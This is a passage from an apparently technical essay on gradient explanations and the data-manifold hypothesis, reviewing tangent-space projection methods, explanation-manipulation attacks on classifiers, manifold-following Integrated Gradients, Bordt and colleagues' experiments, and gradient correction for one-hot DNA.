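3. Choose perpendicular vectors $q_1, \dots, q_d$ of length 1 that span the plane, and set $P = \sum_i q_i q_i^\top$.

They used this method on MNIST and FashionMNIST with $d = 30$, which they chose by checking how well planes of different dimensions reconstructed the images. In the FashionMNIST check, they fitted each plane to 200 neighbors.

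Estimates of MNIST's dimension differ widely, so 30 could be too high or too low. If the true dimension is above 100, the plane leaves out most of the tangent directions, and the projected explanation may omit features the network uses on real digits. If the true dimension is 10, the plane contains about 20 normal directions, and a manipulator can use all of them.

The neighborhood must contain enough points to fit a plane but be small enough that the manifold doesn't curve much inside it, as *Ordered Diffusion Kernels* (2026) explains. On a circle of radius $R$, a neighbor at distance $r$ lies $r^2/2R$ away from the tangent line, so the error in direction is about $r/2R$ and shrinks as the neighbor gets closer. But noise that moves a point off the manifold by $\sigma$ causes an error in direction of about $\sigma/r$, which grows as the neighbor gets closer.

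*Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025) tries to avoid this trade-off by using the shape of the whole dataset. It connects neighboring points in a graph, finds the functions that vary most slowly across the graph, and uses their gradients as tangent directions. Functions that vary mainly with the noise change faster, so they come later when the functions are ordered from slowest to fastest. In *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023) also estimate tangent vectors from functions on the whole dataset. They rescale the distance between two points by how far each is from its own neighbors, so the same setting works in both crowded and sparse regions.

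None of this helps much if the data are too sparse. A CIFAR-10 photo's nearest neighbors aren't variations of it, so a plane through them doesn't show how the photo could change while staying realistic.

### Estimating the projection from an autoencoder

For CIFAR-10, Anders and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into a shorter code $z$ and whose decoder $G$ turns the code back into an image. Each column of the decoder's Jacobian, $\partial G/\partial z$, describes how the output image changes when one number in the code changes slightly. If the decoder produces only realistic images, every column is a tangent direction.

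The columns are generally not perpendicular, and some may be nearly zero. The singular value decomposition $\partial G/\partial z = U\Sigma V^\top$ deals with both problems. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in pixel space, ranked by how strongly the decoder's output responds along them, and the first $d$ of them give

$$P = \sum_{i=1}^d u_i u_i^\top.$$

This works exactly for a perfect, smooth autoencoder. If decoding an image's code always returns the same image, then a small tangent step in the image must produce the same step in the output. The column space of the decoder's Jacobian must therefore contain every tangent direction. Anders and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof for real autoencoders.

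The autoencoders that Anders and colleagues used fell short of this ideal. They trained a separate one for each CIFAR-10 class, for three epochs, using a design called VQ-VAE that replaces each part of the code with the closest entry in a learned list. During training the decoder receives only entries from that list, so the data don't directly determine its slope between them. The projection is supposed to solve much the same problem in the classifier. The procedure took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and they expected ImageNet to be computationally demanding and difficult.

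A decoder can also produce images off the manifold. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) points out that standard decoders don't preserve the data's topology. For example, if the data fall into two separate pieces but the codes form one connected region, the decoder must map some codes to images in the gap between the pieces, and these images are unlike any in the data.

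### Estimates from diffusion models

Diffusion models offer another way to estimate $P$. Given a slightly noisy image, a perfect denoiser returns roughly the nearest point on the manifold, and the derivative of the nearest-point map is $P$. So, in principle, differentiating the denoiser gives $P$.

*Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) applies the same idea to the score, which here means the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, not the classifier's output. Near the manifold, the score changes quickly in normal directions and slowly in tangent ones, so the eigenvectors of its Jacobian with large eigenvalues are normal and those with small eigenvalues are tangent. The paper also notes that a learned score's Jacobian isn't exactly symmetric, so its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular, and that without added noise the score is usually poorly trained off the manifold. Estimating $P$ therefore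 requires some noise, but not so much that it blurs the manifold's shape.

One can avoid derivatives by collecting the denoising corrections that Stanczuk and colleagues used to count dimensions. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) adds a little noise to a point many times, collects the score at each noisy copy, and uses PCA to get both the normal and the tangent directions. The drawback is that the corrections span the normal directions, so finding the whole normal space takes at least $D - d$ corrections for each image explained, or about 3,000 for CIFAR-10 and 150,000 for ImageNet.

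*GeoEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the tangent directions from generated images. It starts from the random noise $z$ that a diffusion model turns into an image $x$, changes $z$ slightly in $m$ random ways, and generates a new image from each version. The differences between these images and $x$ are approximately tangent, and PCA on them gives the $d$ leading directions. The method needs only somewhat more than $d$ generated images and no derivatives. Nearest-neighbor estimates put ImageNet's dimension at 26 to 43, so fewer than a hundred images could be enough.

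Zhang and colleagues also bound the error. The bound grows with the thickness of the region around the manifold where generated images fall, and with the manifold's curvature times the size of the changes to $z$. It shrinks when those changes move the image far along the manifold. The bound applies to at most $d$ differences, so it guarantees that the directions found are nearly tangent, but not that they include every tangent direction.

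The method was built for editing images, where missing a few directions does little harm, but in an explanation a missing direction could be the one that matters. An auditor would also need to find noise that generates the photo being audited. The result would then describe the diffusion model's manifold, which may differ from the manifold of the classifier's data.

### Attacks on projected explanations

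Projection removed most of the visible difference in the experiments with the number 42, but those models had been trained to manipulate the raw explanation. Anders and colleagues therefore also trained models to manipulate the projected explanation, replacing $h_{\tilde g}$ with $\hat{h}_{\tilde g}$ in the loss and keeping the other settings the same. On FashionMNIST, the projected explanations resembled the 42 much less than the raw ones had, even when the weight on the explanation, $\gamma$, increased from 4 to 9.

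This is encouraging, but part of the result comes from the choice of target. Even someone with complete control over a model's gradient can only display pictures in the estimated tangent space. Such a picture's cosine similarity with a target can be no higher than the target's tangent fraction, which is about $\sqrt{30/784} \approx 0.2$ for a target unrelated to 30 tangent directions among 784 pixels. The experiment uses SSIM and absolute values, so this limit doesn't apply exactly, but a 42 would be hard to display whether or not the tangent gradient had changed. A more informative test would measure how far the projected explanation had moved from the original model's. A $\gamma$ well above 9 might also do more damage, while reducing accuracy somewhat.

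If $P$ were exact and the models agreed on the whole manifold, the attack couldn't change the projected gradient. In practice neither condition holds, and because the models agree only approximately at the training images, the attack can still change the tangent gradient somewhat.

Errors in $P$ can matter more, because a manipulator can make the normal gradient as large as they like. If the auditor estimates the bank's tax rate at 38% instead of 40%, the estimated plane tilts by only one degree, but the manipulated model's projected gradient becomes about $(0.9, 17.6, 6.7)$. Gender's share falls from 88% to below 4%, or to 35% with a multiplier of 64. The original model's projected gradient hardly changes, so the error would be hard to notice without a manipulated model to compare.

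The bank could also influence the estimate of $P$. If it gives the auditor records of women only, gender never varies in the data, and any method that estimates $P$ from those records will treat gender as a direction normal to the data and remove it. Estimating $P$ from nearest neighbors can also remove gender, even if the bank hasn't selected the records to hide it. A man and a woman are always at least 2 apart, while two applicants of the same gender are at most about 1.1 apart, so an applicant's nearest neighbors usually all have the same gender. An auditor therefore needs independent data and has to check which inputs the projection removes.

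Even with an exact $P$, someone can add the same function to every class's score without changing any probability. For example, they can subtract the highest score from all the scores and then add $h\cdot x$ to each. The predicted class then has the score $h\cdot x$, whose gradient is $h$ wherever there is no tie for the highest score. The raw explanation is therefore $h$, the picture they chose, and the projected one is $Ph$. As before, explaining the difference between two classes' scores prevents this.

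### Why Integrated Gradients needs more than one projection

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line, most of which usually lies off the data. Two models that agree on the data can have completely different gradients off it, including in the directions tangent to the data at $x$. Projecting with the $P$ for $x$ therefore doesn't guarantee that the two models get the same explanation.

Anders and colleagues project every gradient with the $P$ for $x$, and report that this makes explanations more robust in practice. Ideally, each gradient would be projected with the $P$ for its own point, but a point off the data manifold has no tangent space. Their proof of invariance for Integrated Gradients covers only a flat data manifold that contains the whole path, including the baseline.

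A single projection can fail even when the tangent space is known exactly, as *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) shows for networks that predict directions, such as where a person is looking. The network outputs a vector, and a fixed formula discards its length. The projection applies to the network's output instead of its input, and is exactly $I - pp^\top$, where $p$ is the output vector rescaled to length 1.

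One of the paper's examples is the network $f(a, b) = e^b(\sin a, \cos a)$. The input $a$ sets the output's direction and $b$ sets only its length, so $b$ is irrelevant to the prediction. Along the straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(\pi/2, 1)$, the output turns by 90°. If we compute Integrated Gradients for the two outputs and project only at the end, $b$ gets a score of −2.56, because a change in the output's length near the start of the path counts as a change in direction when measured against the output at the end. Projecting at every step gives $b$ the correct score of 0.

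Bin Zaqy and Bent also tested the exact projection with other attribution methods. On artificial images in which one half couldn't affect the predicted direction, ordinary attribution assigned up to 72% of its total to that half. On a gaze dataset, deleting the 10% of pixels ranked highest by a projected version of Grad-CAM moved the prediction 44% further than deleting those ranked highest by the ordinary version. When the task was to predict an object's rotation, using the full derivative of the final prediction increased the average movement by 14.1°. But a single-number target that also ignored the irrelevant output directions achieved almost none of that gain, so removing those directions isn't enough to make an explanation find the pixels that matter.

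### Paths that follow the data

Since the straight path causes the problem, several methods replace it with a curve $\gamma(t)$ that stays near the data. In Manifold Integrated Gradients, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, train a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns both to compress images and to generate new ones. They then look for the path between the codes of the baseline and the input that minimizes

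$$\frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \Big\lVert \frac{d}{dt}\,G(z(t)) \Big\rVert^2 dt.$$

The result is a geodesic, a shortest path where length is measured by how much the decoded image changes. Decoding points along it gives a series of gradually changing images over which to sum the gradients. An all-black baseline wouldn't normally be on a manifold of pet photos, so Zaher and colleagues added all-black and all-white images to the VAE's training data.

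The experiments used photos of pets and flowers. Maximum sensitivity measures how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly, and infidelity measures how badly the explanation predicts the effect of larger input changes on the output. The last three rows show how similar the heatmaps were before and after the images were altered to produce a misleading Integrated Gradients heatmap.

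| Measure | Pets, straight path | Pets, geodesic | Flowers, straight path | Flowers, geodesic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 7.65 | 1.86 | 15.26 | 3.46 |
| Similarity under attack, VGG-16 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Similarity under attack, ResNet18 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Similarity under attack, InceptionV1 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

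The gains are large, but the setup favors the new method. The attacks targeted ordinary Integrated Gradients, so they don't show what an attacker who knew about the geodesic could do, as Zaher and colleagues acknowledge. The VAE removes some of the perturbation before the explanation begins. The researchers also trained the classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions instead of the original photos, so the path runs through images much like the training data. None of these experiments involved a manipulated model.

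Following the data wouldn't be enough to undo such a manipulation anyway. The straight path from an all-zero baseline to one of the bank's applicants stays in the bank's plane the whole way, yet Integrated Gradients still gives $(0.9, 200.05, -200)$ for the man with an income of 0.5. The normal gradient has no effect on the total, because it is perpendicular to the path. But each input's score multiplies one entry of the gradient by one entry of the path's velocity, and those products only cancel when we add them up. To remove the manipulation, we have to project at every point of the path as well:

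$$\int_0^1 \big(P_{\gamma(t)}\nabla f(\gamma(t))\big)\odot\dot\gamma(t)\,dt.$$

If the path is on the manifold, this formula gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on the manifold. The entries still add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, because the deleted part of the gradient contributed nothing to that sum.

Other methods choose the path differently. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists one that uses a diffusion model to keep the intermediate images realistic, and another that keeps the path near the manifold while trying to avoid steep gradients. For genetic data, *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) follows genotypes that occur in the dataset. It argues that rounding each genetic variant to a valid value isn't enough, because the resulting combination may still be one that nobody in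 the data has.

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also use geodesics, but they measure length by how much the model's output changes. Their path therefore avoids regions where the model is steep, whether or not there are data nearby. This may be useful for a model that has not been manipulated, but anyone who manipulated the model's behavior away from the data would also have influenced the path.

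### Choosing a baseline to make the explanation tangent

*Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations* (Simpson, Costanza and colleagues, 2024) keeps the straight path and changes the baseline. For each image, it uses gradient descent to look for the baseline that minimizes the part of the explanation normal to the tangent space. It estimates the tangent space from an autoencoder, with 10 dimensions for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 144 for CIFAR-10 and a dataset of faces.

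In the paper's examples, more than 91% of the explanation's squared length is tangent, which corresponds to a tangent fraction above 0.95. Common baselines, such as an all-black image or random noise, give much lower fractions. The paper's comparison with chance is too strict, though, because it plots the squared tangent fraction against $\sqrt{d/D}$, the chance level for the unsquared fraction. For 32 × 32 digits, this puts chance at 0.1 when it should be 0.01. On CIFAR-10, explanations from common baselines fall well below the plotted chance line, but this doesn't show that they are less tangent than random vectors.

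A high tangent fraction is also weak evidence here because the method optimizes it. For example, on the bank's manipulated model, Integrated Gradients gives roughly $(0.9, 200, 80)$ for the man with an income of 0.5, using a baseline with gender 0, income 0 and taxes of about 0.28. This explanation is entirely tangent, yet gender accounts for only 0.3% of it.

That baseline is off the data, since people with no income don't pay taxes. Simpson and colleagues require the baseline to be a point on the manifold, and with that restriction their criterion works well in this example. The explanation is tangent only if the baseline is an applicant with the same income and taxes as the man. Choosing a woman with that income and those taxes gives $(1.8, 0, 0)$, which attributes the entire difference between their scores to gender.

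## Image experiments on whether projected gradients are easier to interpret

Projecting gradients could be useful even when nobody has manipulated the model, because ordinary training can leave a lot of noise in the normal directions. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues hypothesized that the more a gradient-based explanation lies in the tangent space, the more structured and explanatory it is. A step in a tangent direction turns a realistic image into another realistic image, for example by thickening a pen stroke, which is a change a person can recognize. A step in a normal direction leads to an image unlike any real one, so a person would struggle to interpret the change.

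In a shorter workshop version from 2023, Bordt and colleagues replaced "structured and explanatory" with "perceptually-aligned". The new wording mostly describes how a heatmap looks to people, which is closer to what they measured in their experiments.

### Why a good classifier's gradient might be tangent

There is also a theoretical reason to expect an ideal classifier to have tangent gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed reading a classifier's scores as a model of the data, in which $\exp f_i(x)$ is proportional to how common the image $x$ is within class $i$. If this model were accurate, the gradient of $f_i$ would equal the gradient of $\log p(x \mid i)$, where $p(x \mid i)$ is the true density of class $i$.

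Bordt and colleagues work out what follows if the data lie near a manifold $S$. Let $\pi(x)$ be the point of $S$ nearest to $x$, let $r$ be the distance between them, and suppose that every class thins out away from the manifold in the same way:

$$p(x \mid i) = \kappa(r)\; p_S(\pi(x) \mid i).$$

Here $p_S$ is the density on the manifold and $\kappa$ describes how the density thins away from it. The $p_S$ factor doesn't change in normal directions. On the manifold, a bell-shaped $\kappa$ is also flat in those directions, so the gradient is tangent to the manifold.

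Slightly off the manifold, though, $\kappa$ adds a normal component to the gradient that points back toward the data and can be very large. If noise with standard deviation 0.1 moves images in 1,014 normal directions, this component has a typical length of about 318. It is the same for every class, so it contains no information about the prediction. Bordt and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the classifier with $\log\big(p(x \mid i)/p(x)\big)$, where $\kappa$ cancels and the gradient is tangent again. Taking the difference between two classes' scores also cancels $\kappa$.

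This argument assumes an ideal classifier, so I think it is weak evidence about trained ones. Training rewards correct probabilities on the data, and networks can give the same probabilities on the data even if their gradients have very different components normal to the data manifold. We therefore have to measure whether a trained network's gradients are tangent to the manifold.

### Building images with a known manifold

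Measuring a tangent fraction requires the tangent space, which nobody knows for real images. Bordt and colleagues avoided this problem by training their classifiers on images produced by an autoencoder.

For their cleanest dataset, MNIST32, they trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits with a code of 10 numbers. They then decoded random codes into new images of 32 × 32 pixels. Every new image lies on the decoder's 10-dimensional manifold, and the decoder's derivatives give the tangent space at each image. They labeled the images with a separate network, trained to predict the original digit labels from the codes and the reconstructed images, which had 96% accuracy on test images. To remove ambiguous digits, they kept each new image with a probability equal to the square of the labeling network's confidence.

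They couldn't do this for photographs, because generators that produce realistic ones tend to need very long codes. If the code is nearly as long as the image, almost every direction counts as tangent. For CIFAR-10, chest X-rays, retinal scans and EMNIST128 (a set of handwritten letters and digits), they instead passed each real image through an autoencoder and kept the reconstruction with the original label. MNIST256 consists of the MNIST32 images enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels.

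| Dataset | Values per image | Code length | Random baseline from these numbers | Classifier's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.10 | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 144 | 0.22 | 94.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 57,344 | 7,168 | 0.35 | 89% |
| Retinal scans | 150,528 | 6,272 | 0.20 | 92% |

The paper gives 0.20 as the baseline for X-rays, but the stated image size implies 0.35. A baseline of 0.20 would be correct if each X-ray had three color channels, which is probably the case because the classifier was first trained on color photographs. The plotted fractions for X-rays run from about 0.15 to 0.40, so a baseline of 0.35 would put many of them below chance.

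### Measured tangent fractions

When Bordt and colleagues split the MNIST32 explanations into two parts, the tangent parts looked like pieces of digits and the normal parts looked like noise. Some tangent parts also made sense as explanations. For an image of a 3, for example, the regions that would complete an 8 had negative values.

These pictures don't show how large the two parts are, because the researchers rescaled both to the same length. The raw gradient's average tangent fraction on MNIST32 was 0.31, so about 90% of its squared length was in the part that looks like noise.

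On all six datasets, every method's average fraction was above the stated random baseline, and the raw gradient scored lowest. Input × gradient scored highest on MNIST32 and CIFAR-10, and SmoothGrad scored highest on the letters, the X-rays and the retinal scans. The paper also says that SmoothGrad didn't improve on the gradient for MNIST32, which contradicts the result that the gradient scored lowest there. To check the MNIST32 ranking, the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, with a new autoencoder, dataset and classifier each time. The ranking was the same in nine repeats, and in the other one no method beat the gradient.

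These fractions are easier to compare with chance using squared lengths, because a random vector's average share is then $d/D$. On MNIST32, the gradient's share is about ten times that. For the CIFAR-10 images in the user study described below, the gradient's average fraction was 0.27, and the square of this is only about 1.6 times $d/D$.

For input × gradient, the random baseline is probably too low. It describes a vector with noise at every pixel, but multiplying by the image removes everything from a black background. Suppose the digit covers a fifth of the image and all tangent directions change only those pixels. Pure noise multiplied by such an image has about 205 nonzero entries instead of 1,024, so its expected tangent fraction rises from 0.10 to

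$$\sqrt{10/205} \approx 0.22.$$

The noise hasn't become any more informative about the classifier. Real tangent directions also change pixels just outside the digit, so the true effect is smaller, but input × gradient raised the average fraction only from 0.31 to 0.40, and the image itself could account for all of that increase. Multiplying random noise by the image would have been a better control.

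Enlarging the digits lowered every method's fraction. Bordt and colleagues suggest that alignment gets harder as $d/D$ falls. This fits the earlier argument about leftover weights, because enlarged images occupy at most 1,024 of the 65,536 dimensions and the training data give no information about the rest. However, they also switched from a small network to ResNet18 for the enlarged images, which may have caused some of the drop.

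### The user study

Bordt and colleagues then asked 30 students, most of whom had no experience with machine learning, to compare pairs of heatmaps. They didn't tell the students that the heatmaps were explanations. Each student made 50 choices in under five minutes, and could always answer that the two images were similar.

| Comparison | Chose the more tangent one | Chose the less tangent one | Similar | Average tangent fractions |
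|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32, tangent part or normal part: which is more structured? | 580 | 0 | 20 | 1 and 0 |
| MNIST32, two explanations of one image: which is more structured? | 315 | 143 | 142 | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, input × gradient or gradient: which better highlights the object? | 217 | 36 | 47 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

The first result was 580 to 0, but the instructions nearly guaranteed a one-sided outcome. They showed the students randomly placed red and blue dots as an example of an unstructured image, and the normal parts look much like that. The study also never compared the projected gradient with the raw gradient, which is the comparison that matters for deciding whether to project. Since the raw gradient is mostly normal, the projected one would probably have won, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

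The second comparison is a better test of the hypothesis because both heatmaps were complete explanations. When the students had a preference, they chose the heatmap with the larger tangent fraction 69% of the time. But the two explanations could come from different methods, and input × gradient produces both the largest tangent fractions and the cleanest backgrounds, so the students may have just liked heatmaps without speckle around the digit. The tangent fractions differed by only 0.06 on average, so I suspect the students were responding at least partly to something else.

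The same problem is worse in the CIFAR-10 comparison, because one method's heatmap was always the more tangent of the pair. Multiplying a gradient by the photo copies some of the photo into the heatmap, so the object's outline can appear regardless of what the network computes. The 300 choices also covered only 15 pairs of heatmaps, which is a small sample of images even if the students largely agreed.

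### Removing pixels and retraining

The study also used remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a heatmap. ROAR removes the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important in each image, then trains a new classifier on the altered images. The more accuracy the new classifier loses, the better the ranking.

A network may fail on altered images merely because it has never seen anything like them. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a general weakness of tests that delete or blur inputs, because the network must extrapolate to such images. ROAR trains a new classifier on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar.

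On MNIST32, input × gradient did best of the four explanation methods, and it also had the highest average tangent fraction. Bordt and colleagues then tested a ranking based on the tangent space alone. Write $e_i$ for the vector that changes only pixel $i$, by 1. The pixel's score is the tangent fraction of that vector,

$$\lVert P e_i\rVert = \sqrt{P_{ii}},$$

so a pixel ranks highly if the realistic variations of the image change it a lot. This ranking beat all four explanation methods.

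But it would be the same for any network, including an untrained one, and it still did better at ROAR than explanations of the actual network. So the test must mainly measure where the images contain useful information, not which of that information a particular network uses.

The two thermometers from the beginning illustrate the difference. Suppose a model uses only thermometer 1, and we remove that input and retrain. The new model uses thermometer 2 and is just as accurate, so by ROAR's measure thermometer 1 was unimportant. It is indeed unnecessary for accurate predictions on this data, but the original model relied on it entirely.

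How well the tangent space works also depends on the dataset, as Bordt and colleagues point out. In MNIST32, everything that varies is part of the digit. They mention BlockMNIST, a task from Shah, Jain and Netrapalli's *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, where the images also contain something irrelevant to the label. Suppose we put an object unrelated to the label next to each digit, and the object varies in 10 ways, independently of the digit. The squared scores $P_{ii}$ always add up to the dimension of the manifold, which is now 20, so the object's pixels get 10, or half of the total importance.

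### Random tangent vectors

An explanation method that ignored the network and returned a random vector from the tangent space would always have a tangent fraction of 1, the best possible value. Bordt and colleagues show examples of such vectors on MNIST32. These vectors also look structured, but the structure has no particular relevance to the classification.

Random tangent vectors, used as explanations, would fail a basic sanity check by Adebayo and colleagues, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. The vectors wouldn't change, because they don't depend on the weights. Bordt and colleagues conclude that alignment with the tangent space can only be a necessary condition for a good explanation, and that an explanation must also be related to the model.

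I think the objection weakens the user study more than the paper acknowledges. On MNIST32, the tangent part of any vector at a given image is a weighted sum of the same 10 patterns, and the network determines only the weights. If random weights also produce a structured picture, the 580 to 0 result mostly reflects the decoder that made the patterns. The students should also have compared the tangent parts of real explanations with random tangent vectors. If they couldn't tell these apart, projection would make heatmaps look better without making them more informative about the network.

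The hypothesis may not even give a necessary condition. On the rounded square from the earlier theorem by Bordt and colleagues, the gradient is normal to the data at about half of the inputs, yet it identifies the coordinate that determines the class.

### How alignment changes during training

During training on MNIST32, as described earlier, Bordt and colleagues saw the gradient's tangent fraction start at the random baseline, rise and then decline.

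Projection also calls for caution because it could make an untrained network's heatmap look much like a meaningful explanation. Before training, the network has learned nothing about digits, and its gradient is no closer to the tangent space than random noise is. Projecting that gradient would still produce a combination of the 10 digit-like patterns.

The decline complicates using the tangent fraction to measure how well a network can be explained, because it would imply that networks are easiest to explain when only partly trained and get harder to explain as they fit the labels better. That could be true if later training adds small, irregular adjustments to fit difficult images. But those adjustments are part of how the final network works, so an explanation that leaves them out is simpler partly because it is less complete.

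Bordt and colleagues trained one network on random labels for 3,000 epochs (passes through the data). Its gradients were also more tangent to the data manifold than random vectors are. A network's gradients can therefore be partly aligned with the manifold even when the labels it learned are unrelated to the images' content.

### What the autoencoder counts as structure

For the reconstructed datasets, "tangent" means a direction in which a particular decoder's output can change. These directions may include many in which real images don't vary. The CIFAR-10 code has 144 numbers, but nearest-neighbor estimates by Pope and colleagues put the dataset's dimension between 13 and 26. If those estimates are right, more than 100 of the supposed tangent directions are normal to the data.

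The X-ray autoencoder's code is a grid of 28 × 32 positions with 8 numbers at each, or 8 numbers for every block of 8 × 8 pixels, so the decoder can draw roughly 8 patterns per block. Image compression similarly keeps a few smooth patterns in each block and drops the fine detail. A high tangent fraction on these images might mean little more than that the heatmap is smooth enough to compress well. The retinal autoencoder has the same design, and SmoothGrad, which is designed to reduce speckle, scored highest on both datasets.

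One can also define the manifold using a network's internal features instead of pixels. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) computes separate tangent scores for pixels, for the features of an ordinary network, and for the features of a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations. It scores edited images, not attributions, but attributions would also depend on the choice of representation. A change that is tangent in one representation could be partly normal in another, and the data don't determine which one an explanation should use.

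### Clear heatmaps and faithful heatmaps

A heatmap is faithful if it correctly shows what the network responds to. The user study didn't ask about faithfulness, and the students couldn't have judged it, since they knew nothing about the networks. The CIFAR-10 question came closest, but a heatmap that highlights the object is faithful only if the network uses the object. If a network recognizes ships by the water around them, a faithful heatmap should highlight the water, and the students would have rated it lower for doing so.

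The same assumption appears in the medical examples. Bordt and colleagues write that the raw gradient wrongly highlights the pupil in retinal scans, while SmoothGrad highlights regions away from it. The raw gradient's heatmap is wrong only if the classifier ignores the pupil, which they didn't test. Perhaps a doctor should ignore the pupil when diagnosing retinopathy, but the classifier may not. If it relies on an irrelevant feature near the pupil, SmoothGrad's clearer heatmap hides a problem that explanations are supposed to reveal.

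Sometimes a noisy gradient accurately describes the network. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) points out that ReLU networks can rely on individual pixels, which makes their gradients noisy. It argues that methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother but less faithful explanations because they in effect explain a simpler substitute for the network. Projection doesn't reduce faithfulness in quite the same way, because the tangent gradient correctly predicts how the score changes along the data when the tangent space is right. But it can't show how the network would respond to changing a single pixel if that change moves the image away from the data.

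### Larger images and transformers

Later work has mostly used the tangent fraction without testing whether it correlates with interpretability. For example, Simpson and colleagues call their tangentially aligned explanations user-friendly, but they cite the 2023 paper for this and ran no user study or faithfulness test. Their images were also small. Searches for work from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of the user study or the retraining test on larger images, and none of these experiments on transformers, which most current language models and many image models use.

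The closest thing to a replication comes from privacy research. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured the tangent fraction of input gradients for two convolutional networks that recognize faces in 64 × 64 color images. They estimated the tangent space with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The autoencoder compresses each image's 12,288 values into 256 numbers, so the random baseline is about 0.14. The two networks scored about 0.15 and 0.18.

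In squared length, this is only about 1.1 and 1.6 times the random share, compared with ten times on MNIST32. This may be partly because the autoencoder handles images of every kind, so many of its 256 directions probably don't correspond to realistic changes in a face. Gradients that follow real variation in faces could look almost random when measured against all 256 directions.

Peng and colleagues also measured gradients of the loss, which are weighted sums of the gradients of the class scores, on artificial faces at 224 × 224 pixels. They took the tangent space from a face generator with a 512-number code, which gives a random baseline of 0.058. The measured fractions were again only slightly higher than the baseline.

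They then fine-tuned one of the small-image networks to raise its tangent fraction, which went from 0.175 to 0.406. Its gradients showed more recognizable facial features, but its test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 91.8%. The change in appearance agrees with the hypothesis, although the researchers judged the pictures themselves. Nobody tested whether the clearer gradients also better revealed what the networks used to recognize a face.

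## Tests on DNA sequences and text

Experiments on DNA are easier to judge than those on images. The standard encoding of DNA confines the data to a flat space whose normal directions are known exactly, so researchers don't have to estimate them. Researchers can also plant known patterns in artificial sequences and check whether an explanation highlights them.

### A known normal direction at every position

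A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. One-hot encoding turns each letter into four numbers, one per possible letter, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. In the order A, C, G, T, the letter G becomes $(0, 0, 1, 0)$. A sequence of $L$ letters therefore has $D = 4L$ input values, and at every position $l$ they satisfy

$$x_{l,A} + x_{l,C} + x_{l,G} + x_{l,T} = 1.$$

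Raising one of the four numbers without changing the other three breaks this rule, so the result doesn't encode any sequence. Yet each entry of the gradient measures the network's response to such a change.

The normal direction at a position is $n = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$, which has length 1. If $g$ holds the four gradient entries there, the normal part of $g$ is

$$(g\cdot n)\,n = \frac{g_A+g_C+g_G+g_T}{4}\,(1,1,1,1).$$

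To remove the normal part, we therefore subtract the average of the four entries from each of them. Different positions share no entries, so we can do this separately at each one. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo proposed this correction for genomic networks in 2022. It is the projection $P$ for the flat space that the encoding defines.

Suppose the letter at some position is G and the gradient there, in the order A, C, G, T, is $(0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.0)$. Input × gradient keeps only the entry for the letter that is present, so it gives G a score of 0.4, which suggests that G raises the prediction. Subtracting the average, 0.5, from each entry before multiplying gives a corrected gradient of $(0.4, 0.2, -0.1, -0.5)$. G's score is then −0.1, because G contributes slightly less to the prediction than the average letter at this position.

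The difference between any two letters' entries is the same in the original and changed gradients. For example, replacing G with A changes the input by $(1, 0, -1, 0)$, and both gradients predict a rise of 0.5 in the output.

The uncorrected scores are easy to manipulate. For any numbers $\lambda_l$, one can add

$$\sum_l \lambda_l\,(x_{l,A}+x_{l,C}+x_{l,G}+x_{l,T}-1)$$

to a network's output. This is zero for every possible DNA sequence, but it adds $\lambda_l$ to all four gradient entries at position $l$. Only a quarter of the directions are normal here, so the general bound $d/D$ is a weak $3/4$. But input × gradient shows one number per position, and there is one free $\lambda_l$ per position, so for any given sequence a manipulator can set every displayed score to whatever they like. The correction undoes this completely.

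Training without deliberate manipulation also leaves some of the same arbitrariness. In a convolutional filter that reads one-hot DNA, each example changes the sum of the four weights by the same amount at every filter position, because exactly one of the four inputs is 1. If that sum starts out 0.3 higher at one position than at the next, plain gradient descent preserves the gap (ignoring any padding at the ends of the sequence). The earlier argument about leftover initial weights therefore applies partly to DNA, although it didn't fit convolutional layers for images.

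### More than one way to remove the ambiguity

Biologists had already met this problem in simpler models that assign a parameter to each letter at each position. In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the physicists' term "gauge freedom" for a change in the parameters that leaves every prediction the same. Fixing the gauge means choosing one of the equivalent sets of parameters.

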